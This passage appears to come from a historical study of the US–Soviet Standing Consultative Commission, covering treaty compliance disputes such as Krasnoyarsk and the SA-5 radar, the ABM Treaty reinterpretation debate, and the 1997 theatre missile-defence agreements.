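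People who make this argument tend to overlook that senators also approved the clause allowing technical changes, so a commission that stays within the clause is acting with their consent. A two-thirds vote is also not majority rule. Of the 97 senators who voted on New START, 33 could have blocked it, and the House of Representatives had no vote.

Leaving the text alone is also risky, because new weapons can change a treaty's effect without a Senate vote. If a country deploys 20 intercontinental drones that no definition covers, the limit of 700 stays on paper but applies to a smaller share of that country's weapons.

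## Resolving ambiguous conduct: the Standing Consultative Commission, 1973–1989

The SCC interpreted the agreements mostly in response to particular silos, radars and missiles. Its record up to 1979 is fairly easy to follow because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed a State Department report on every compliance question, along with testimony by Graybeal and Buchheim. The questions arose under the ABM Treaty and the 1972 Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

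Neither government raised a compliance question in the commission until the special session of early 1975. By mid-1979 the United States had raised eight and the Soviet Union six. Graybeal's list has only five Soviet questions. It leaves out the one about the American PAVE PAWS early-warning radars, which the Soviets raised in October 1978, almost two years after he had left the commission.

| Raised by | Question | How it ended |
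|---|---|---|
| United States | Did an SA-5 air-defence radar track ballistic missiles in tests? | The Soviets denied a violation; the tracking stopped; the SCC agreed on detailed rules in 1978 |
| United States | Were new silos of an unfamiliar design for missiles? | The Soviets said they were launch-control facilities; the United States came to agree and closed the matter in 1977 |
| United States | Was the SS-19 missile too large? | It broke no agreed limit; the SALT II negotiators took over the subject |
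| United States | Were the Soviets late in dismantling old ICBM launchers? | The Soviets admitted it and caught up during 1976 |
| United States | Were the Soviets hiding more of their missile programmes? | The United States concluded in early 1975 that concealment was no longer growing |
| United States | Did a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula create an unlawful test range? | The Soviets said the range had existed in 1972; the SCC clarified the rule on test ranges |
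| United States | Did a net over a test silo hide forbidden changes? | The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied, but removed the net |
| United States | Did the Soviets misreport the dismantling of surplus ABM test launchers? | The launchers were already inactive; the United States asked for accurate reports in future |
| Soviet Union | Did shelters over Minuteman missile silos hide forbidden changes? | The United States made them smaller in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
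| Soviet Union | Was the United States letting SCC business reach the press? | The two sides discussed it; the Soviets did not formally raise it again after March 1978 |
| Soviet Union | Could the United States reactivate 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers? | The United States described their condition; SALT II exempted them |
| Soviet Union | Was a radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, part of a missile defence? | The United States explained its other uses |
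| Soviet Union | Had the United States properly dismantled a missile-defence site at Malmstrom, Montana? | The United States showed photographs from before and after |
| Soviet Union | Did PAVE PAWS and other large radars lay the base for a national missile defence? | The United States supplied technical information; the Soviets took note |

In a written answer to Senator Charles Percy, Buchheim claimed that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had resolved American concerns. This fits most of the American questions but not the one about the SS-19, which the Soviets kept deploying. Some of the Soviet questions also came up again, including the one about PAVE PAWS, which was back on the commission's agenda in 1985.

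American officials also looked into suspicions that they decided not to raise. In 1975, for example, some information suggested that the Soviets might be blinding American satellites with something like a laser. Analysts traced the incidents to large fires at breaks in Soviet natural gas pipelines. Press reports still alleged a violation, and officials had to explain the fires in public.

### Silos and shelters

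The unfamiliar silos would have been a serious breach of the freeze on launchers if they had held missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) put their number at about 150, enough to add roughly 9 percent to a permitted Soviet total of 1,618. They were cylindrical, like missile silos, and reportedly had doors that could blow open and suspension equipment like that in launchers.

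The Soviets said the new silos were launch-control facilities, a specific claim that American analysts could test against what they saw at the sites. Even the Heritage Foundation, which distrusted much of the official account, thought it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles where American surveillance was bound to find them. But it also asked whether the Soviets had dismantled the control facilities that the new silos replaced. If not, the new ones might have a second purpose. The State Department did not address this in its account, although it promised to keep watching the sites.

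The Soviets had a similar difficulty with American silos. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means, and the United States was putting shelters over its Minuteman ICBM silos while crews worked on them. Shelters used between 1962 and 1972 covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 the Air Force began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet for a programme to modernise and harden the silos. Four to twelve were in place at any time, and each stayed up for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

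The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out bad weather. That was probably true, but they blocked the view of Soviet satellites whatever their purpose. Graybeal called this the only "real and legitimate" compliance question the Soviets had raised in the SCC.

In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its own by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification, but the Americans replied that they had done enough. In November 1978 the Soviets raised the issue at the SALT II talks, where it had become more important because the treaty would limit missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The Soviets therefore needed to distinguish the silos of the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads, from those of the Minuteman II, which carried one.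 The United States gave up the shelters in May 1979, and the negotiators wrote a ban on such shelters into an understanding attached to SALT II.

In early 1977, the Americans saw a large net over a silo that the Soviets were converting at a test range. They complained that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement covered the activity but later took the net down. Both governments could change their conduct without admitting a violation, and this seems to have been fairly easy to arrange in private.

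### The SS-19 and a definition only one side accepted

The SS-19 caused more trouble because the two governments had never agreed on the rule the United States wanted to apply. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans mainly wanted to stop the Soviets from deploying more of the very large SS-9. They asked to define heavy missiles by volume, and the Soviets refused.

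On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the American delegation therefore stated unilaterally that the United States would regard as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. That was the Soviet SS-11, at about 69 cubic metres. The SS-19, which began to replace it, was about 45 percent larger, at about 100 cubic metres by the Heritage Foundation's figures.

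Graybeal thought the Soviets had refused the American definition because they already knew how large the SS-19 would be. The missile was inconsistent with the American statement but not with the Interim Agreement. He told the senators that a unilateral statement was useful for announcing what the United States intended to do but could not bind the other side, and that they should not read Soviet silence as agreement. His view of silence was more cautious than the later view of the International Law Commission, which sometimes treats silence as assent.

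The only physical limit the parties had agreed on was that neither would increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. According to Graybeal, this kept an SS-9 out of a silo built for an SS-11, but "no one should have dreamed" that it solved the problem of the SS-19. The rule was also ambiguous about which dimensions could grow. Making a cylindrical silo 15 percent deeper would increase its volume by 15 percent, but making it 15 percent wider as well would increase its volume by about 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the agreement, said the negotiators had meant to allow 15 percent in only one dimension, or possibly shared between the two.

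The SCC could do little about this dispute except let the Americans explain why it concerned them. The SALT II negotiators then set the boundary between light and heavy missiles, which their predecessors had left undefined. They based it on a missile's launch weight and its throw-weight, which is roughly the weight it can send towards a target. They set the boundary at the SS-19, so the United States agreed to count that missile as light after earlier calling it heavy.

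Senator John Glenn feared that the Americans were repeating their mistake. They had announced that their own new light missile would not exceed 90,000 kilograms at launch or 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, and the Soviets had said nothing about the figures. Both governments agreed that the SS-19 marked the boundary between light and heavy missiles, but they had not agreed on its launch-weight or throw-weight.

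### The SA-5 radar and the meaning of a test

Graybeal ranked the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, as the most important of the American questions for US security. Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving air-defence systems the ability to counter long-range ballistic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". Without such a rule, a country could build a national missile defence and call it air defence.

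The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode", so in April 1972 the United States offered its own reading. A radar would count if, for example, it took measurements of a target re-entering the atmosphere, or worked with an ABM radar or interceptor under test at the same range. The United States exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation, which means recording what happens at a test range.

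During 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they flew into a Soviet test range. The Soviets might have been using it to record the tests, upgrading the SA-5 to intercept missiles, or gathering data for some other missile defence. An upgrade would have required many more tests and visible changes to other parts of the system, which the Americans never saw.

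When the United States raised the question, the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. They added that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for safety and instrumentation, and pointed to the American statement of 1972. Graybeal admitted that the statement "may have hurt us". Soon afterwards, the radar stopped tracking missiles.

The timing suggests that the complaint worked, although the Soviets may simply have finished what they were doing. In either case the two governments still had different ideas about what the treaty allowed. They discussed its wording in the SCC during 1977 and 1978, and on 1 November 1978 the commissioners initialled the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*. It defined testing in an ABM mode by what each piece of equipment had done since the treaty's signature:

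- An interceptor missile counted if an ABM radar had guided it against a long-range missile, even if it missed, or if it had left an ABM launcher and an ABM radar had guided it.
- A launcher counted if it had launched an ABM interceptor.
- A radar counted if it had tracked a long-range missile and guided an interceptor towards it, or had tracked and guided an interceptor. It also counted if it had tracked a long-range missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was doing either of those things.

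The definition excluded early-warning radars, radars for tracking objects in space, radars serving as national technical means, and equipment built and used only for instrumentation. It also excluded other radars when a missile merely passed through their field of view during normal operation.

A separate section on air-defence radars at test ranges addressed the SA-5 dispute most directly. The radars could still protect a range from aircraft, but neither side would use them to measure long-range ballistic missiles in flight. This removed the exception that the United States had offered in 1972 and the Soviets had later cited in their defence. The parties also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time.

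The text also covered Kamchatka, naming it and Sary Shagan as the Soviet Union's ABM test ranges in 1972. It named White Sands and Kwajalein Atoll as the American ranges. A party that created another range had to notify the SCC within 30 days of starting certain construction work.

Accompanying statements by the commissioners give some of the detail. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) set out where each side could put phased-array instrumentation radars, which steer their beams electronically. The rules depended on a radar's "potential", its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. A radar with a potential above three million could stand only at an ABM test range. A weaker one that measured long-range missiles could also stand where such missiles came down in tests, and a weaker one that did not measure them could stand anywhere. *Statement by Commissioner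 Ustinov* gave the Soviet side's understanding in the same words.

These arrangements took effect without ratification on the day the commissioners initialled them. They went far beyond the treaty's few words, but they explained an existing prohibition and did not change how many interceptors or launchers either country could have.

The commissioners also allowed for a technology that did not fit their definition. In all their tests for an interceptor, they assumed that an ABM radar guided it. If an interceptor could do without one, perhaps by finding the target with its own sensors, the parties would have to hold further discussions and agree in the SCC on how the term applied. Like START I's later instruction about redesigned missile front sections, this provision required an agreement if a stated assumption failed, but it set no deadline and no interim rule.

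### From concurrent testing to concurrent operation

The rule against testing two kinds of equipment at once could be hard to verify. If an air-defence radar at a test range was switched on during a missile test, its owner could say that it was guarding the range and was not being tested. The other side might not be able to tell from satellite observations whether that was true.

In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding*, signed in Geneva on 6 June 1985, the two countries agreed not to launch long-range missiles towards an ABM test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. Observers no longer had to work out why someone had turned the radar on. The countries made an exception for when a hostile or unidentified aircraft suddenly appeared, after which the country concerned had 30 days to explain what had happened.

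The 1985 wording replaced a question about purpose with one about whether equipment was switched on, which was much easier to check. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* quoted an unnamed official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as saying that this text and another on reducing the risk of nuclear war "break no new ground". That is fair in the sense that neither set a new limit on weapons.

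The SCC's understanding set a clearer rule for the future but did not end the political dispute over earlier tests. Later that year, Steve Symms, a Republican senator from Idaho, argued in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* that the administration should call concurrent Soviet testing simply a violation, not a "highly probable" one.

Graybeal had warned the senators about this kind of drafting in 1979. He said treaties needed clear definitions of what they limited, but exact numerical limits could cause problems. If the SALT I negotiators had put numbers on testing "in an ABM mode", they might have invited the other side "to design around the limitations". More general language often left a government freer to challenge behaviour that worried it. He also thought the negotiators had been right not to define "deliberate concealment measures" too closely, partly because an exact list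 of forbidden measures would have revealed to the Soviets what American intelligence relied on.

Suppose a treaty banned air-defence radars from tracking any target faster than three kilometres a second. Engineers could test a radar against targets moving at 2.9 kilometres a second and learn most of what they needed without breaking the rule. If the treaty instead had a general ban on testing the radar against long-range missiles, the other side could challenge those tests, although the side running them might dispute what the ban meant.

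The SS-19, by contrast, is a good argument for numerical limits, because the Soviets could exploit the lack of one. The 1978 statement combined the two approaches. It described the functions a radar performed, such as tracking and guiding, and used a number mainly to decide where certain radars could be located. This seems a sensible compromise, but which rule applied could still depend on a radar's purpose, which was the subject of the hardest dispute in the commission's history.

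### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a very large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

If the radar was for early warning, its location violated the ABM Treaty's rule that such radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar on the coast can detect approaching missiles, but it is exposed to attack and cannot watch much of the country behind it. One deep inland can track incoming warheads over the country, which makes it more useful for guiding interceptors. Because such radars take years to build, the negotiators hoped that restricting their location would prevent either country from preparing the slowest part of a national missile defence in advance.

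A separate 1972 agreed statement limited phased-array radars with a potential above three million, but exempted those for tracking objects in outer space or serving as national technical means. The Soviets said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites and other objects in space. If this was true, its location was lawful.

The United States did not believe the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials said that it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, faced the wrong way for space tracking, and filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage towards the north-east. However, a large radar can do both early warning and space tracking. The Americans had themselves told the SCC in 1978 that PAVE PAWS, an early-warning system, would track objects in space as a secondary function. They could reasonably distinguish a main purpose from a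 secondary one, but the treaty contained no technical test for doing so. The SCC's detailed rules of 1978 did not help because their location limits were written for instrumentation radars, not space-tracking ones.

The United States raised the radar in the SCC in the autumn of 1983. The Soviets repeated their explanation in later sessions, and the Americans continued to reject it. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later his administration called it a violation without qualification.

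The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a collection of classified papers on the commission's October session that year, suggests how crowded the agenda had become. All the American agencies agreed on how to pursue Krasnoyarsk. They also planned to pursue the encryption of missile-test data, the new SS-X-25 missile, upgrades to air-defence missiles and several other subjects. They prepared answers to Soviet complaints about PAVE PAWS, President Reagan's research programme on space-based defences, and the modernisation of American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

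In the autumn of 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work on the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States stopped modernising its radars at Thule and Fylingdales. Washington refused because it considered its own radars lawful and did not want to reward the Soviets for ending a violation.

In the SA-5 case, the Soviets stopped tracking missiles without admitting anything, and the unfamiliar silos turned out to have an innocent use. At Krasnoyarsk, however, they had an enormous building in the wrong place and could not satisfy the United States without abandoning it. Because they had told the SCC that it was for space tracking, abandoning it would also have undermined their own account.

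The dispute therefore moved to political leaders. In September 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished radar, and the next month they announced a pause in construction. The United States demanded that they dismantle the radar, and after the five-year review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988 it declared that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar remained.

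In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, at a meeting in Wyoming that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. The two foreign ministers had settled the question themselves, six years after the United States first raised it in the SCC and after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy towards the West.

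### What supporters and critics wanted from the commission

Graybeal suggested to the senators several ways to use the SCC better. He wanted private messages between leaders, such as those Henry Kissinger had exchanged with the Soviet ambassador, to support the commission's work and not replace it. He also wanted congressional committees to have a clearer role in the American process. He thought the two countries should resolve each compliance question on its merits, without linking it to others. If negotiations on a future treaty stalled, he suggested, they could use the SCC to amend existing agreements on urgent matters.

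That last proposal was the most relevant to new weapons, but *SCC* records that neither government had taken it up by the mid-1980s. Graybeal returned to the subject with the arms control analyst Michael Krepon in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988). It cites a *Science* article about the 1985 agreement, "Agreement Breathes New Life into SCC", whose title is much more hopeful than the unnamed official's remark.

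Critics thought that the commission had helped the United States tolerate violations. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The Heritage Foundation had argued in its 1978 paper that disputes over technical details could obscure what Soviet conduct revealed about intentions. It thought the Soviets might be taking small advantages whenever American attention slipped. Intelligence sources counted 64 Soviet missile submarines at sea, for example, when the limit was 62. The Carter administration replied that the extra submarines had not yet begun sea trials and so did not count.

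The Heritage Foundation later accused the State Department of treating the Krasnoyarsk radar as a "mere technical violation" that called only for more persuasion. The foundation had a point about the radar's importance. An early-warning radar takes years to build, so a government that waited for a good explanation could find that the other side had finished it.

The late dismantling of Soviet ICBM launchers is a less dramatic test of the critics' argument. By early 1976 the Soviets were supposed to have dismantled 51 launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, but they had not finished dismantling 41 of them within the four months allowed. The delay violated a procedure written in the SCC, and Graybeal considered it the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether it also breached the treaty the procedure was meant to protect. McCrory would not say, but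 Graybeal replied that the procedures were as legally binding as any other international agreement.

The Americans demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was done, and the State Department reported that the Soviets complied. The penalty was modest but tied directly to the breach. Graybeal did not believe that the Soviets had too many working launchers during the delay, and McCrory knew of no evidence that they ever had, so the breach probably gave them little military benefit. A public accusation would probably have added little. The critics had a stronger case with the SS-19, which did increase Soviet striking power, but there the two sides had not agreed on a rule that the Americans could enforce.

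By the 1980s supporters were complaining too, saying that the Reagan administration did not want the commission to work. Jerry Everard, who wrote a thesis on arms control, believed that the administration "heavily downplayed" the SCC in its first term (*Arms Control Discourse*). A former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency went further in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a late-1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. He claimed that Weinberger had ordered the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, to use the SCC only to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to discuss questionable practices with them.

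The classified papers of 1985 partly support this but suggest a messier situation. In a covering memorandum, a CIA official described the administration as "once again highly fractured" over its plans for the commission, as it had been for several years. One dispute was over a Soviet proposal for another way of dismantling missile launchers on submarines, so that the Soviets could more easily convert the submarines to other uses.

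The State Department wanted to negotiate and hoped to get rules for dismantling bombers in exchange. Those rules might force the Soviets to give up as many as 30 Bison aircraft that they claimed, unconvincingly, to have turned into tankers. The Defense Department and the military chiefs wanted to refuse, because the Soviets could refit the old submarines with cruise missiles and threaten the United States with them again. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred to wait. The commissioner favoured engaging the Soviets on the proposal. So at least some American officials still wanted to use the SCC for more than accusations, and it had produced two agreed texts as recently as that June.

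The Defense Department's objection was substantive. It worried that the Soviets could use the proposed technical procedure to put an old submarine to a new use, which was the sort of change a standing commission was supposed to consider. Because the agencies disagreed, the American delegation could not take a position to Geneva until the White House chose one.

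## New missile-defence technology under the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty's negotiators had also given the SCC a task concerning weapons that did not yet exist. In 1972 lasers that could destroy missiles were still being researched, so the negotiators could not sensibly limit their power or numbers. They addressed such weapons in Agreed Statement D, one of seven agreed statements in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day the treaty was signed.

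The statement concerned any missile defence based on "other physical principles" whose parts could substitute for interceptor missiles, launchers or radars. If such a system appeared, specific limits on it would be subject to discussion under Article XIII, which set out the SCC's mandate, and agreement under Article XIV, which governed amendments. The SCC could therefore discuss a laser defence, but permitting one would have required amending the treaty.

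Agreed Statement D also restricted what the parties could do in the meantime. Its stated purpose was to ensure that neither side deployed missile defences except as Article III provided, and Article III provided only for interceptors, launchers and radars at the permitted sites. Neither party could therefore deploy a laser defence until both agreed to amend the treaty. This was firmer than the SCC's 1978 provision for interceptors that worked without a radar, which had no interim rule. But Agreed Statement D did not make clear how much work a country could do on such a defence before deploying it.

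### The narrow and broad readings

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would protect the whole United States from nuclear missiles. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of which would work from orbit. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers on land.

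On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of systems using new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that this appeared to conflict with basic provisions of the treaty and with what earlier administrations, and Reagan's own, had said about it. McFarlane's reading came to be called "broad" and the older one "narrow", though the two differed less than those names suggest.

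| Activity | Fixed laser on the ground | Laser on a satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing, narrow reading | Allowed | Banned by Article V |
| Development and testing, broad reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deployment, either reading | Banned without an amendment | Banned without an amendment |

The dispute began with the list of interceptors, launchers and radars that followed the words "currently consisting of" in Article II. Supporters of the narrow reading took the list as examples, so in their view Article V covered a laser in orbit. Supporters of the broad reading took it as the full definition. They argued that Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and that Agreed Statement D was the only rule for anything newer.

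The best argument for the broad reading was that the narrow one made Agreed Statement D superfluous. If Article II already covered lasers, Article III already banned their deployment. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper printed in the Congressional Record, made this argument. Supporters of the broad reading also pointed out that the statement referred to future systems being "created", which seems to assume that someone may create them.

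Both points had reasonable replies. Agreed Statement D made an implied ban explicit and set a test for new devices, which counted if they could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar and not merely assist one. A country could also lawfully create a new system by developing a fixed, ground-based version at a test range. And the statement called the future devices "ABM systems", the same term Article V used for what it banned in space. The narrow reading fits the text better, mainly because the broad one requires ignoring the word "currently".

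The day after McFarlane's appearance, Paul Nitze, by then a special adviser to Reagan, sent him a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which called the legal question ambiguous. Nitze wrote that the negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted, accepting only the limit on deployment in Agreed Statement D. Eight other American negotiators, including the head of the delegation, Gerard Smith, later said publicly that the Soviets had shared the narrow view.

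Nitze was more definite about policy. He thought the traditional reading allowed the whole SDI programme then planned, which would cost $26 billion over five years, so abandoning that reading would provoke Congress, America's allies and the Soviet Union for a freedom the United States did not yet need. He also thought that reading the treaty's sentences in isolation would weaken the American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar, which depended on reading an exception in the light of the whole treaty. The Soviets relied on the exception's wording alone.

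Secretary of State George Shultz soon announced a compromise. The administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep SDI tests within the narrow one for the time being.

### Why the fight took place outside the commission

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan in early 1987 that an abrupt change would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions", the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported. In March he published a detailed attack on the legal opinion of Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Sofaer conceded faults in his review of what officials had told the Senate in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

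Sofaer did not give up his conclusion. In May Reagan sent Congress a new 300-page study in which Sofaer argued that the treaty was ambiguous and that the Senate had been misled about its meaning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. The Foreign Relations Committee answered with a 106-page report. Its main finding, according to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*, was that the administration could not reinterpret the treaty unilaterally.

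Besides making legal arguments, Nunn threatened to slow the approval of any treaty on medium-range missiles by demanding its complete negotiating record, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty* reported. Late in 1987 Congress used its budget power to bar SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and it renewed the restriction in the following years. The Senate's condition on the INF Treaty arose from the same dispute.

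The SCC had little part in this, although the Soviets complained there about SDI. Agreed Statement D called for discussion once a new system had been created, and none existed in 1985. A government can also announce its own reading of a treaty without a commission. Most importantly, the main dispute was among Americans, over whether a president could depart from what the Senate had been told, which Soviet delegates in Geneva could not settle.

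The two governments had a second forum, the Nuclear and Space Talks, which opened in Geneva in March 1985. The State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the period describes how the debate over the readings ran alongside these talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* says the two sides negotiated over the treaty's future there and accuses the Soviets of using the talks to try to kill SDI. Until September 1989 the Soviets refused to sign a treaty on long-range missiles unless the United States accepted the narrow reading, and their delegates on the SCC had no comparable leverage.

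### Separating theatre defences from strategic ones

The next problem came from theatre missile defences, a more ordinary technology that protects troops and allies in a regional war. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot defences had limited success against them. The United States was already developing better theatre defences. The ABM Treaty did not limit them, but the rule at issue in the SA-5 dispute also barred both sides from giving them the ability to counter "strategic" ballistic missiles.

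The treaty did not define "strategic". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains how this caused difficulty. The 1972 limits covered the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres, so a missile with that range could count as strategic. By the 1990s both countries had retired such short-range submarine missiles, while China had a land-based theatre missile, the CSS-2, that could fly 3,500 kilometres. A defence built to stop the CSS-2 might therefore fall under the treaty because of the retired SS-N-5.

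A missile's speed is a good guide to its range because the missile coasts for most of its flight after its engines stop. If we ignore the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will carry it a given distance is given by v² = 125 × s / (1 + s), where v is in kilometres per second and s is the sine of half the angle that the flight spans around the Earth's centre. A flight of 1,400 kilometres needs about 3.5 km/s, one of 3,500 kilometres about 5.2 km/s, and one of 10,000 kilometres about 7.2 km/s. These speeds are close to the reported figures of about 5 km/s for the CSS-2 and at least 7 km/s for modern strategic missiles.

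Faster targets are harder to hit because they leave less time to intercept them. A warhead moving at 5 km/s covers its last 500 kilometres in 100 seconds, and one moving at 7 km/s takes about 71. A faster interceptor can protect more territory in that time. Ignoring acceleration time, an interceptor flying at 2.8 km/s can travel 280 kilometres in 100 seconds, while one flying at 4.5 km/s can travel 450 and cover about two and a half times the area.

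The United States and Russia disagreed over whether to draw the line by the speed of the target or the speed of the interceptor. When talks began in the SCC in 1993, the United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had been shown to be able to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 km/s. Russia feared that the Americans would use advanced theatre defences against its missiles regardless of the test results, so it wanted to limit the interceptor's speed to 3 km/s, along with the number and location of theatre defences.

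Russia's speed limit would have allowed the US Army's main programme, Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), but ruled out the faster interceptors the Navy was considering. In July 1994, according to NTI, the United States offered separate limits of 3 km/s on land, 4.5 km/s at sea and 5.5 km/s in the air. Then the Republicans won control of Congress and objected to the talks, which stopped for the first half of 1995. When the talks resumed, the United States proposed 3 km/s as a dividing line between two sets of rules rather than a limit.

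The delegations reached an initial agreement on the slower interceptors in June 1996. In October Russia refused to sign it without a second agreement on the faster ones, and the United States cancelled the signing ceremony. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. Their joint statement, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), set out the main elements of the second agreement. The SCC then completed the texts, and representatives of five countries signed them in New York on 26 September.

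### The speed and range limits of 1997

The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) sets out the rules for slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) sets out those for faster ones.

| | First Agreed Statement | Second Agreed Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
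| Maximum target range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors based in space | Not covered | Banned |
| Does a system within these limits comply with the treaty? | Yes, automatically | Each country judges its own system |

Suppose the United States tests two systems against a target that imitates the CSS-2, with a speed of 5 km/s and a range of 3,500 kilometres. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s, so THAAD would meet all three conditions of the first statement. The parties would have to treat it as a theatre defence, without needing to consider how it might perform against a Russian missile.

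The Navy Theater Wide system, with an interceptor expected to reach just under 4.5 km/s, would come under the second statement. The test would be lawful under that statement, but this would not settle whether the system complied with the treaty. American officials would still have to check the system against the SCC's 1978 definition of testing in an ABM mode. They had already done so and concluded that the programme was lawful, but Russia could question that conclusion in the SCC.

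If the Americans instead tested THAAD against a target flying at 7 km/s, it would lose its automatic protection, and officials would have to judge it by the 1978 definition too. The same test of the Navy system would violate the second statement.

The target limits had the advantage of applying to events in a test, which another country had some chance of observing, but they were less precise than they looked. Some arms control specialists argued that an interceptor proven against a 5 km/s target would still have some capability against one at 7 km/s, because performance declines gradually with target speed. The rules might therefore allow a theatre defence that could stop some strategic missiles. These specialists also disliked the second statement's principle that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic force. The treaty had barred giving an interceptor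 any capability against even one strategic missile, but under the new standard a country could ask whether its defences would stop enough missiles to matter.

Critics in Congress worried that the United States would "dumb down" its faster interceptors to avoid long arguments with the Russians. The administration replied that all six of its main theatre missile-defence programmes could go ahead.

The parties expected to revise these arrangements. The second statement required them to use the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to discuss questions about faster systems as the technology evolved. Under the SCC's *Joint Statement on the Annual Exchange of Information* (1997), each party would report every year on matters such as whether it planned sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 km/s or tests against missiles with several warheads. If a change of plan worried another party, they would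 consult in the SCC and could consider amending the second statement.

This procedure was more practical than Agreed Statement D because it began with a country's plans rather than a finished weapon. But the two sides already disagreed about what it meant. The Clinton administration insisted that consultation gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought the parties had to agree before the United States could deploy a faster system. The Helsinki compromise had let the country that built a fast interceptor decide whether it was lawful, which was the hardest question.

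### Four successors and a demand to vote

Neither statement could take effect until a third document did, a memorandum on which states had succeeded the Soviet Union after it dissolved at the end of 1991. Russia had inherited most of the Soviet missile-defence equipment, but some early-warning radars were in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and the test range was in Kazakhstan. If Russia were the only successor, much of the old Soviet system would be in places the treaty did not allow, because the treaty restricted the location of early-warning radars and banned the transfer of missile defences to other countries.

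The memorandum named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as joint successors. Together they could have one missile-defence site, and the rule on radars would use the edge of their combined territory instead of the Soviet border. They could keep using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those countries consented.

The Clinton administration argued that the memorandum did not amend the treaty, because presidents had usually decided questions of succession without the Senate and the numerical limits stayed the same. Many members of Congress replied that it gave rights and duties to states that had not had them before and redrew the border that determined where radars could go. Both descriptions were fair, since the memorandum reproduced the 1972 bargain about as closely as possible but also decided which radars Russia could lawfully build and operate.

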